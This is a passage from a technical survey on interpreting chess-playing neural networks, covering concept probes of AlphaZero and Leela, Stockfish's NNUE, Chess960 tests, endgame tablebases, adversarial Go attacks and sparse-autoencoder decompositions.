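Stockfish's imbalance term becomes harder to read from the network's later layers after about 100,000 training steps, even though the network is still getting stronger. McGrath and colleagues connect this with Sadler and Regan's earlier suggestion that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalances differently from Stockfish. They also give two possible explanations for the fading. The network may use the number in a further calculation and then discard it, or it may keep the number in a nonlinear form that the probe can't read. In either case, AlphaZero could be evaluating imbalances with a different formula from Stockfish's, which would be a new weighting. But the fading alone doesn't show what that formula is or whether it is better.

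Other researchers can't check these results on the original AlphaZero networks, but the basic pattern also appears in Leela networks. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated the probing on an older family of Leela networks, whose 20-block convolutional design matches AlphaZero's much more closely than Leela's later transformers do. They tested eight concepts at twelve stages of training, with random labels as a control, and found plots very similar to AlphaZero's. The concepts were all yes-or-no facts, such as whether a player has doubled pawns or can capture the enemy queen. They didn't test Stockfish's total score or any of its graded terms, so the evidence for the imbalance result still comes only from AlphaZero.

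### Why a probe can fail

Club players learn early that pawns on the same colour of square as their own bishop get in its way. McGrath and colleagues' probes could barely read the number of such pawns from any layer of the network. AlphaZero may play as well as it does without counting these pawns, since it could judge the bishop's prospects in some other way. But the probes could also have failed for reasons that have little to do with AlphaZero's knowledge.

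The sparsity penalty may be one reason the probes failed to read some concepts. Most of these concepts involve pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty may affect pawn concepts more because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. A formula that covers many squares needs many weights, which the penalty discourages.

The difference between the two sides' piece counts shows how large this effect can be. It is an exact linear function of the raw input, yet the probes couldn't read it from the input, though they could read each side's count. An exact formula needs a weight for every type of piece on every square where it can stand, about 600 weights. Because the difference is small in most positions, those weights reduce the error much less than they do for a side's total, which falls steadily as the game goes on. Once the network was trained, the probes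 could read the difference, and they did so better in deeper layers, which suggests that the network had gathered it into a few activations. A score near zero may therefore mean only that the information is spread across too many values for this kind of probe to read, even if it is present in linear form.

It is natural for AlphaZero's network to spread information about a feature across many activations, because its layers keep the shape of the board. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of 64 activations, one for each square, in which a positive number marks an enemy queen that can be captured there. Together, these would contain complete information about queen captures. But queens are attacked far more often on some squares than on others, so a sparse probe might give weight only to the common squares and miss the rest.

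A probe can also fail because researchers have defined the concept in the wrong terms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known case, a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for the state of the board had high error rates, and researchers at first concluded that the network stored the board in a more complex form. Those probes classified discs as black or white. Linear probes worked once researchers classified discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, which was how the network represented them and which suited its task. Probes might likewise find some of the pawn concepts they missed in AlphaZero if researchers defined those concepts differently.

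The low score for Stockfish's threats term could also reflect the disagreement about value described earlier. This is more plausible because other probes detect specific threats, such as the capture of a queen or a mate in one, with high accuracy, so AlphaZero is unlikely to miss threats in general. McGrath and colleagues think that either the network values threats differently from Stockfish or much of the information is distributed or nonlinear.

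Even if a probe's failure proved that AlphaZero lacked one of Stockfish's features, this would show only that AlphaZero can play without that feature. It would not show that AlphaZero has something Stockfish lacks.

### What high scores leave open

Even if every probe had succeeded perfectly, AlphaZero could still know more than the probes tested, because a probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined and calculated. Each linear probe picks out one direction in a layer's space of 16,384 dimensions. The evaluation terms and the 116 added concepts come to about 130, so their probes would involve at most about 130 directions. AlphaZero might not use all the others, but the probes would not test what those directions contain.

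The probes predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations, so the quarter of the variation they miss is the part of Stockfish's judgement they failed to recover, not extra knowledge in AlphaZero. Some of these errors have a pattern, and the largest include positions where a queen is about to be captured. To find out what Stockfish's features miss, researchers have to predict AlphaZero's judgement from those features.

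A middling score also doesn't show whether the network's measure is better or worse than Stockfish's. If AlphaZero had its own measure of danger to the king, better than Stockfish's and only loosely related to it, a probe for Stockfish's king safety would partly succeed because the two measures overlap. A network with a poor copy of Stockfish's measure could produce the same score.

In the plots, most scores stop rising after about the tenth layer, halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either choose moves or compute features outside their list, and say that understanding these layers will take new techniques. The second half of the network is therefore a reasonable place to search for any quantity that AlphaZero computes but no Stockfish feature measures. However, those ten layers could easily be used just to choose between moves, without computing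 any new quantity.

The scores also don't show whether the network uses what the probes can read. McGrath and colleagues point to parallel work on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Researchers used probes to see what an AlphaZero-style player's network represented, and behavioural tests to see which concepts the player acted on. They found that the search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. Such a player can therefore act on a concept that its network doesn't yet encode, which is another reason not to infer from its games what the network encodes. Concepts for short-term planning in the endgame were clearest in the last layers, while those for long-term planning were clearest in the middle layers. If chess is similar, a researcher who probes only the final layer could miss much of the strategy.

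### Stockfish's own network

Stockfish 14.1 suited Pálsson and Björnsson's study because it contained both a handcrafted evaluation and a learned one, NNUE. They calculated both evaluations for 100,000 positions from a Leela dataset, then probed NNUE at its input and after its first hidden layer. They went no deeper because the network then compresses the information heavily and sends it through one of eight sub-networks, depending on the number of pieces left. Their probes penalised the squares of the weights, which keeps the weights small without forcing most of them to zero, so sparsity was less of a problem than in the AlphaZero study.

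Every handcrafted term was easier to read after the network's first layer than at the input. The gain was largest for the "winnable" term, which lowers Stockfish's evaluation in endings that are hard to win. The score for how well this term could be read more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed. The values read for king safety and threats matched Stockfish's poorly.

Pálsson and Björnsson also tried the reverse, predicting NNUE's evaluation from the handcrafted terms. They report that a weighted sum of the terms explains less than half of the variation. The exact figure is doubtful, because the contributions they list for the separate terms add up to about 75 per cent. Either way, about a quarter or more of the variation is unexplained. King safety contributes about 2 per cent to the prediction of NNUE's evaluation, compared with 9 per cent for the handcrafted evaluation.

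To find out whether NNUE knows less about king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where NNUE and the handcrafted evaluation favoured opposite sides. The handcrafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, and NNUE was more realistic. NNUE also did better with forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. They conclude that the network has found a different and more effective way to judge king safety. Their inspection was informal and covered only positions where the evaluations strongly disagreed, so it can't show how often NNUE is right. But it is a good example of how a handcrafted feature can get a low score even though the network is better at judging what that feature was meant to measure.

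The same could be true of AlphaZero's low score for threats, although the two networks differ in size and training. NNUE also has no policy head. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that a network can therefore learn to recognise such threats without learning to predict moves.

### Standard chess and Chess960

McGrath and colleagues trained and tested their probes on ordinary human games, so a probe could pass the test by relying on something that merely accompanies a concept in those games. Testing the probes on a different kind of position can reveal this. Lomasov and colleagues did so with DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer, training probes on standard chess and testing them on Chess960.

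For standard chess they took positions from six themes of the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960 they assembled 240 positions, 40 for each theme, labelled by players rated above 2200. They used two simple linear methods. One searches for a sparse direction along which positions with the concept score higher than those without it, and the other is logistic regression, much like McGrath and colleagues' probe for yes-or-no concepts. Guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy.

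| Theme | Sparse direction, standard | Sparse direction, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
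| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns more than on abstract understanding. But in their table, accuracy falls by only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and every score stays well above guessing. The drop may also come from the probes. A probe trained only on standard chess may rely on incidental features of standard positions, and it would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented the concept equally well in both. Training probes on Chess960 alone didn't raise the scores much, and lowered several, but they had only 240 positions to learn from.

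They also found that accuracy fell with depth, from about 70–85 per cent in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65 per cent in layer 15. They take this as a sign that the network's computation becomes alien to humans as it nears its output. The decline is less general in AlphaZero, where accuracy levels off for most concepts and falls for only some.

The candidate move itself may explain at least part of the early success. The transformer receives this move along with the position, and Lomasov and colleagues probed the activations for the move it preferred. If that move advances the g-pawn, a probe may need little more than the move to recognise the theme "advancing the f, g and h pawns". A probe trained on the raw input would have revealed this, but they report none. Their third method, a small neural network that used the activations for the whole input, did worse than both linear methods, scoring 57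 to 67 per cent on standard chess and 52 to 59 per cent on Chess960. It had more information and more parameters than the linear methods, so it seems to have done worse because it had too few training examples.

The experiment would be worth repeating on Leela's convolutional networks, with Stockfish's features as the concepts. A program can calculate most of those features for any legal position, so researchers could label 100,000 Chess960 positions as easily as 240. If a probe for mobility trained on standard games still worked on those positions, it would be much harder to argue that the probe relied only on patterns from human openings.

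## What Stockfish's features fail to explain in AlphaZero's judgement

Researchers reverse the probing test by using Stockfish's features to predict the output of AlphaZero's value head. The remainder, which the features fail to predict, should include any new quantity in AlphaZero's evaluation, but it will also include new weightings, calculation and AlphaZero's own mistakes. The test covers only the value head, so it would miss knowledge that affects only the policy head's choice of moves.

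### Predicting the value head from concepts

McGrath and colleagues carried out a simple version of the reverse test. For each position, they put the values of several concepts into a list **c** and predicted the value head's output with the formula

*v̂* = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

where **w** contains one weight for each concept and *b* is a constant. They chose **w** and *b* to minimise the average absolute error,

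(1/*N*) Σ |*v̂*ₙ − *v*ₙ|

where *v*ₙ is the value head's actual output for position *n*. They fitted the formula on 100,000 positions, kept another 30,000 for testing, and repeated the fit for networks saved throughout training. They tried squared errors too, but those systematically made the piece weights too small.

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the value head uses it as its last step. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2, an invented figure, and a queen has 9.5 times as much. An extra pawn raises the prediction for a level position from 0 to 0.20, but for a side already a queen ahead, only from 0.96 to 0.97. Under a formula without tanh, this flattening would look like a disagreement between AlphaZero and Stockfish, although it only means that a side with a won game has little left to gain. *PAWN* (2026), a study of piece values with neural networks,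 describes the same effect, in which further losses change the expected result less and less once a player has lost a knight or bishop.

For their first fit, McGrath and colleagues used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the values that beginners learn. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) gives exact figures from a closely related fit:

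| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to AlphaZero's games | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Most common human scale | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

This fit predicted the results of AlphaZero's self-play games, not the output of its value head. The paper warns against treating the figures as definitive, because the games were less varied than human games and tended to last longer. Even so, the figures give no sign that AlphaZero's average piece values are unusual.

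The second fit used six terms from Stockfish 8, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights would be comparable. The 2022 version by McGrath and colleagues reports when each term gained weight, based on three training runs:

| Training steps | Weights in the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | None clearly different from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space differ from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility differ from zero but remain small |
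| 32,000 and beyond | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially; imbalance gains a minimal weight and soon returns to about zero |

The probes could predict Stockfish's imbalance score from early layers but not from the last, which is consistent with its negligible weight here. But AlphaZero's evaluation may still depend on the mix of pieces. The formula gives imbalance one weight for all positions, so if AlphaZero's evaluation rose with Stockfish's imbalance score in some kinds of position and fell with it in others, the two effects could cancel out.

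These weights describe the part of AlphaZero's judgement that the features explain, but the formula is too simple to isolate new knowledge in the rest. It omits Stockfish's terms for pawn structure, passed pawns and the placement of individual pieces, so the remainder would include things that Stockfish measures. It also can't give king safety more weight when the centre is open, so every weighting that depends on context would end up there too. Pálsson and Björnsson's reverse test on Stockfish's own network also used a weighted sum, so the same objection applies to the quarter or more that it left unexplained.

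### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

The clearest example of a disagreement between the two evaluations comes from a probe that McGrath and colleagues used to predict Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of AlphaZero's fully trained network. They examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest squared errors, or about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12.

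A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance. McGrath and colleagues say they found it in the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, without adjusting the cut-off. The activations for these positions also tended to lie close together, which suggests that the network represents them similarly.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that these positions are the half-finished exchanges described earlier. Stockfish resolves such exchanges with its quiescence search, while AlphaZero's value head may have to score them as they stand. If the network already accounts for the recapture, a probe trained on its activations will rate White's position higher than Stockfish's count of the pieces does. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the errors well.

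So the 12 positions show a small piece of calculation and no new strategic idea. Other errors may show even less, because McGrath and colleagues caution that many are probably failures of the probe.

### A stricter version of the test

A better remainder test would replace the weighted sum with a flexible model, such as a neural network, that takes all of Stockfish's feature values as input. Under the rule adopted earlier, anything the model can compute from those values counts as a new weighting. The model needs enough training positions, or its errors will look like knowledge that only AlphaZero has. To check that it has enough, researchers can add positions until the remainder stops shrinking. They can also test the same model by training it to predict Stockfish's total score, which it should reproduce almost perfectly.

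Researchers have to fix the list of features in advance. If they kept adding detail until the list gave the square of every piece, the model could learn to play chess from it. The unexplained part of AlphaZero's judgement would then disappear, whether or not AlphaZero knew anything that Stockfish's features miss.

Stockfish searches before it applies its features, so the next test should do the same. Researchers would run a quiescence search from each position, calculate the features where it ends, and use them to predict AlphaZero's value for the original position. This should remove errors like the 12 queen captures. But a position with no captures pending may still contain a fork or a mate in two, so researchers should repeat the test after searches of two, four and six half-moves. If the part of AlphaZero's value that the features don't explain keeps shrinking as the search gets deeper,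 AlphaZero's advantage there comes from calculation.

Finally, the remainder has to predict what is true about the position. The following example uses invented numbers, all on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1 and from White's point of view:

| Position | AlphaZero's value | Weighted sum | Flexible model | Flexible model after captures | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Black's king is exposed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
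| B: White can recapture a queen | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C: The pawns are blocked | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| D: The material is unusual | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average size of remainder | | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | |

The weighted sum misses AlphaZero's value by 0.45 on average. The flexible model reduces this to 0.35, mainly because it gives more weight to king safety in positions like A. Playing out the captures corrects the large error in B and brings the average down to 0.15. Most of the remaining difference comes from C and D, where AlphaZero differs from the model by 0.25 in opposite directions. According to the true values, AlphaZero is right about C and wrong about D. If we count only the differences that the true values support, the average falls to about 0.06, all of it from C.

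With thousands of positions, researchers could summarise this last check in one number. Let *m* be the flexible model's prediction after captures and *z*\* the true value. They would fit

*z*\* − *m* = γ(*v* − *m*)

where *v* is AlphaZero's value. If γ is 1, then on average AlphaZero is fully right to depart from the model. If γ is 0, its departures contain no useful information. In the example, the least-squares estimate is γ = 0.0625 / 0.13, or about 0.48, so on average the truth lies about half as far from the model's prediction as AlphaZero's value does.

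A positive γ would be good evidence that AlphaZero's value head contains information the features lack, but it wouldn't show what that information is. Position C might contain a good plan that Stockfish has no term for, or a tactic seven moves deep. A strong player would have to examine many positions like it to see what they have in common.

### Endgame tablebases and deep search

For positions with few pieces, researchers can look up the true value in an endgame tablebase, a database that stores the result of perfect play. Programmers usually build one by retrograde analysis, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as working backwards from the end of the game. The program begins with every checkmate. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing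 changes, and the positions left unmarked are draws.

Free tablebases cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free seven-piece set. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that tablebases are better judges than engines because they play perfectly within their range, while engines generally can't guarantee that their moves are correct.

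In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with tablebases for endings with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In endings with a king and pawn on each side, the stronger of their two networks made mistakes without search in 20,884 of 4.7 million positions, or 0.44 per cent. A search of 400 simulations reduced the mistakes to 423.

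In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's value head gave the drawing move 0.91 and neither winning move more than 0.85, and the search chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. If Stockfish's features had indicated a draw after that move, the large gap between their estimate and Leela's 0.91 would have looked like extra knowledge, but the tablebase shows that Leela's value was an error.

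*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested both engines without search on endings with three to five pieces. Leela made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of won positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.47 and 1.67 per cent for Stockfish 15.1. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings but worse in most of the five-piece ones. The paper also separated the four-piece positions where only Leela erred from those where only Stockfish did. Testing what Stockfish's features fail to explain requires the same kind of comparison. But Stockfish 15.1 uses a learned evaluation, so the results don't show how the handcrafted features would compare.

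Tablebases give the result of perfect play, but training teaches AlphaZero's value head to predict the results of games between imperfect players. If one side usually misplays a drawn ending, a value of 0.3 for the other side may be a good forecast even though perfect play gives 0. Researchers should therefore check how often AlphaZero wins from such positions before calling the difference an error.

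The other drawback is that seven-piece endings contain little of what made AlphaZero's play famous, such as long-term sacrifices and attacks on a castled king, which usually happen with many more pieces on the board. Researchers can estimate the true value of these fuller positions with a deep search, but every search relies on an evaluation. Stockfish's search may share the blind spots of its features, and Leela's may share AlphaZero's. If both engines, given plenty of time, agreed with AlphaZero's initial judgement rather than with the model built from Stockfish's features, that would be more convincing than the result from either engine alone.

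### How AlphaZero-style networks go wrong

Researchers can detect evaluation errors without knowing a position's true value by comparing positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports 200,000 such comparisons for Leela, using both rotations and reflections. Leela's two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent. In each case, at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong by at least half the difference.

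These evaluations came from Leela's network and search together. Giving the search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish was also inconsistent, with both its handcrafted and its learned evaluation, so the problem isn't unique to neural networks. Similar pairs would be a useful control for the remainder test, because chess knowledge isn't needed to explain a remainder no larger than the usual difference between mirror images.

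A system trained with AlphaZero's method can also badly misjudge positions in a simple game that it plays perfectly. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained such a system on noughts and crosses and compared its value head's predictions with the true value of every legal position. The system played optimally, but its value head sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In some of these positions the policy head still chose the winning move, and the search kept the value head's mistakes from showing in the system's play.

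McGrath and colleagues took their positions from human games, and AlphaZero would rarely reach some of them in its own play. A large unexplained remainder in such a position could easily be the kind of error that Grupen and colleagues found. Repeating the test on positions from AlphaZero's own games would show whether the remainder is concentrated in positions that were rare in its training.

Programs similar to AlphaZero can make obvious mistakes in Go. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning and looked for cases where a program then chose a clearly bad move. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against networks without search. With two added stones, they also misled KataGo, a leading open Go program, in 58 per cent of the games they tested when it used 50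 simulations per move. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed that 90 per cent of the moves were obvious mistakes.

Later attacks won whole games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. It could win even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to beat several superhuman programs the same way without a computer's help.

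Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all the defended programs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature of the board that amateurs learn easily.

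These attacks show that a network trained like AlphaZero can be far stronger than any human player and still lack a simple human concept, though none of them involved a chess network, and chess may offer fewer opportunities for them. In chess, such a gap would also produce a remainder, because Stockfish's features would be right and AlphaZero wrong.

The Go results also limit what researchers can learn by comparing networks. The weakness appeared in several programs, in both convolutional networks and transformers, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. If the same remainder appears in two AlphaZero networks, or in AlphaZero and Leela, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still be a mistake that both networks learned from self-play.

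## Decomposing the network without a list of concepts

Researchers cannot identify an undefined quantity in AlphaZero's network from a large remainder or a set of probes. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a list of concepts also biases their picture of AlphaZero towards the concepts on that list. To look for undefined quantities, researchers can break the network's activations down into recurring patterns and then work out what each pattern represents.

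### Factors in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues tried this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers by adding together a few patterns. They arranged a layer's activations for each position as a table **Z** with 64 rows, one per square, and 256 columns. They then looked for two smaller tables, **Ω** and **F**, that minimise

‖**Z** − **ΩF**‖²

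with no negative entries in either. **F** holds 36 factors, each a fixed pattern of 256 numbers that is the same for every position. **Ω** gives the weight of each factor on each square. Because the patterns can only add up and never cancel out, each tends to capture a recognisable part of the whole. The weights can be drawn as shading on a chessboard, so a person can look for what the shaded squares have in common.

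The researchers fitted the factors for each layer on 10,000 positions, which gave 720 factors across the 20 layers. One factor at the start of the network marks squares up to three squares away that the player's pieces can reach by moving diagonally towards the upper right of the board. Two layers later, another marks the opponent's diagonal moves at full length. A factor in the third layer counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. In layer 18, a factor seems to mark good squares for the player to move to, such as the square of an undefended enemy queen.

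None of this is new to chess players. The count of attackers resembles the inputs to Stockfish's mobility and king safety terms, and the "good squares" factor looks more like AlphaZero's conclusion about the position than a reason for that conclusion. But McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in the later layers, where the probes also stopped finding new concepts. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the later activations may no longer line up with the squares of the board, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

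Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later proposed repeating the factorisation on Leela. He also suggested finding out how the network computes a feature, starting near its first or last layers. Researchers have since decomposed several of Leela's networks, though with newer methods than NMF.

### What single activations respond to

McGrath and colleagues also looked at activations one at a time. For an activation *z* and an input number *x*, which is 1 if a certain piece stands on a certain square and 0 otherwise, they calculated the covariance

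cov(*z*, *x*) = E[*zx*] − E[*z*]E[*x*]

where E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. A large positive covariance means that the activation tends to be higher when the piece is on that square.

One activation aligned with the square e4 tracks a pair of opposing central pawns in every layer. Another first tracks an enemy bishop in the centre, then in later layers an enemy pawn on e4, and finally a knight on c3 that attacks e4. Some apparent patterns are side effects of the data. One first-layer activation detects a pawn on d3, a bishop on e3 and a knight on f3, but its covariance map also shows rooks in the corners, which can't affect a first-layer activation at e4. The rooks appear because this set-up occurs mostly in the opening, before the rooks have moved.

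The method also treats every piece separately. An activation that responds only when a bishop and a knight work together would produce much the same map as one that responds to either piece alone. Any new chess knowledge AlphaZero has is more likely to concern combinations of pieces than single pieces, so covariance is a poor tool for finding it.

### Sparse decomposition

A network can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, provided it rarely uses many concepts at once. Researchers call this superposition. If AlphaZero's network does this, 36 factors are far too few, and a single activation mixes several concepts. Researchers can instead look for a very large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls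 this dictionary learning.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to reconstruct the activations of the network under study. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give its standard form as

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**₁) + **b**₂)

**x̂** = *W*ₔ**f** + **b**₁

where **x** is the list of activations and **f** gives the strength of each learned feature. The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

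‖**x** − **x̂**‖ + λ‖**f**‖₁

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping most features at or near zero. Nobody specifies what any feature should mean.

Rui Lin and colleagues used two variants of this idea on Leela's BT4 network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. For the MLPs they used transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features describe a step of the computation:

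**z** = Top-*K*(*W*_E **x** + **b**_E)

**ŷ** = *W*_D **z** + **b**_D

Top-*K* keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose *K* is 2 and four features have values 0.3, 2.0, −0.5 and 0.9. Top-*K* keeps only the second and fourth. The predicted output is then 2.0 times the second feature's direction, plus 0.9 times the fourth's, plus the constant **b**_D.

For attention they used low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). The strength of a Lorsa feature on square *i* is

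*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (**w** · **x**ⱼ)

Here **w** · **x**ⱼ is a number read from the activations on square *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that goes from square *i* to square *j*. The feature multiplies its own direction by *z*ᵢ and adds the result to the activations on square *i*. Each term in the sum is one square's contribution, so a researcher can see, for example, that a feature active on h7 gets its value from a bishop on d3.

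### Half a million features in Leela

Lin and colleagues trained these modules on 800 million examples, one for each square of about 12.5 million positions from rated human games on Lichess. Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 can be active on any one square. With two modules in each of BT4's 15 layers, that makes 491,520 features.

The copies account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in every module's output, and fit worst for attention in the middle layers. Researchers cannot use this method to find any knowledge in the part that the copies fail to reproduce.

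Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored a selection of features from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind each one was. The consistency score measures how much a feature's active squares seemed to have in common.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players didn't see which squares each Lorsa feature drew on, which probably lowered its score. The gap between features and neurons is good evidence that the decomposition finds units that make more sense to people. But the complexity scores are modest, so the typical feature doesn't seem to be a deep strategic idea.

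Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of 21 features and used precision and recall to measure how well it matched the feature's activity. Precision is the share of squares where the feature is active that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active.

| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A pawn belonging to the player to move | 100% | 100% |
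| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen behind the king | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square of the same colour as the player's king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| The starting square of the move BT4 prefers | 88.0% | 1.7% |

High precision means more for a rare pattern than for a common one. Half the squares on the board have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would reach about 50 per cent precision. Very few squares are the target of a mate threat, so 67 per cent is much harder to reach by chance.

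### Tracing a missed checkmate

To find out which features affect a move, Lin and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They replaced the activations **h** with

**h̃** = **h** + α*a***d**

where *a* is the feature's strength and **d** its direction. Setting α to −1 removes the feature. The change in the move's probability measures the feature's effect. In their main example they kept the 200 features with the largest effects, then removed each one again to see which later features became weaker or stronger. The result is a diagram, which they call a reasoning pathway, with features as points and their effects on one another as links.

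In this example, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 supports. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and prefers capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn, at 35.8 per cent. The pathway pointed to several features, which they then tested:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from carrying information about the bishop from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
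| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Make a feature for squares guarded by the enemy rook active on h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The g2 pawn affects BT4's choice of move even though it has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn's feature changes that choice almost exactly as removing the real pawn does, which is strong evidence that the feature represents the pawn. Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn protects White's queen and makes the position seem safe, so BT4 chooses a cautious move.

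Their evidence for this explanation is weaker. The mating move gained less than 4 percentage points when they suppressed the feature that they believe links the pawn to the queen's safety, compared with more than 60 when they removed the pawn feature. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore come through something else. The failure is also unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6 per cent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles without search.

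Another of their examples comes closer to superhuman judgement. BT4 correctly prefers a knight sacrifice that their player rated above 2100 might well have missed. The pathway suggests three reasons: the sacrifice opens a file for a rook, prepares a queen check and lets a bishop develop. Some of these reasons concern future moves. Any strong player would recognise each of them, so the example shows BT4 combining familiar ideas well.

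In the pathways from 1,000 random positions, the features that mattered for BT4's chosen move were increasingly concentrated on the move's starting and destination squares in later layers. This fits McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaZero's later layers may be choosing moves. But BT4's policy head scores each move from exactly those two squares, so the pattern may come from that head's design, which AlphaZero doesn't share.

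### Sparse methods on other chess networks

Dictionary learning can miss things that a network is known to represent. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a language model trained on the move lists of 16 million human games and never given the board as input. For each of 768 simple facts, such as whether there is a white knight on f3, they found the learned feature that matched it best. The average match was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while linear probes scored 0.98. Combinations of features recovered the whole board with a score of 0.85, against 0.98 for the probes. The same method applied to a network with random weights scored only 0.11 on the first test and 0.01 on the second, so the features do reflect what the model had learned. But a dictionary that captures the positions of the pieces imperfectly could also miss a concept that nobody has thought of.

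In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) worked with Leela's convolutional networks, which are closer to AlphaZero's. He paired positions from a good line of play with positions from a worse one, adapting an approach from Schut and colleagues' search for concept vectors. He trained part of the dictionary to represent what the two positions share, and the rest to represent how they differ. The dictionary had 2,048 features, about 73 of them active at a time, and reproduced the activations with an *r*² of 0.81.

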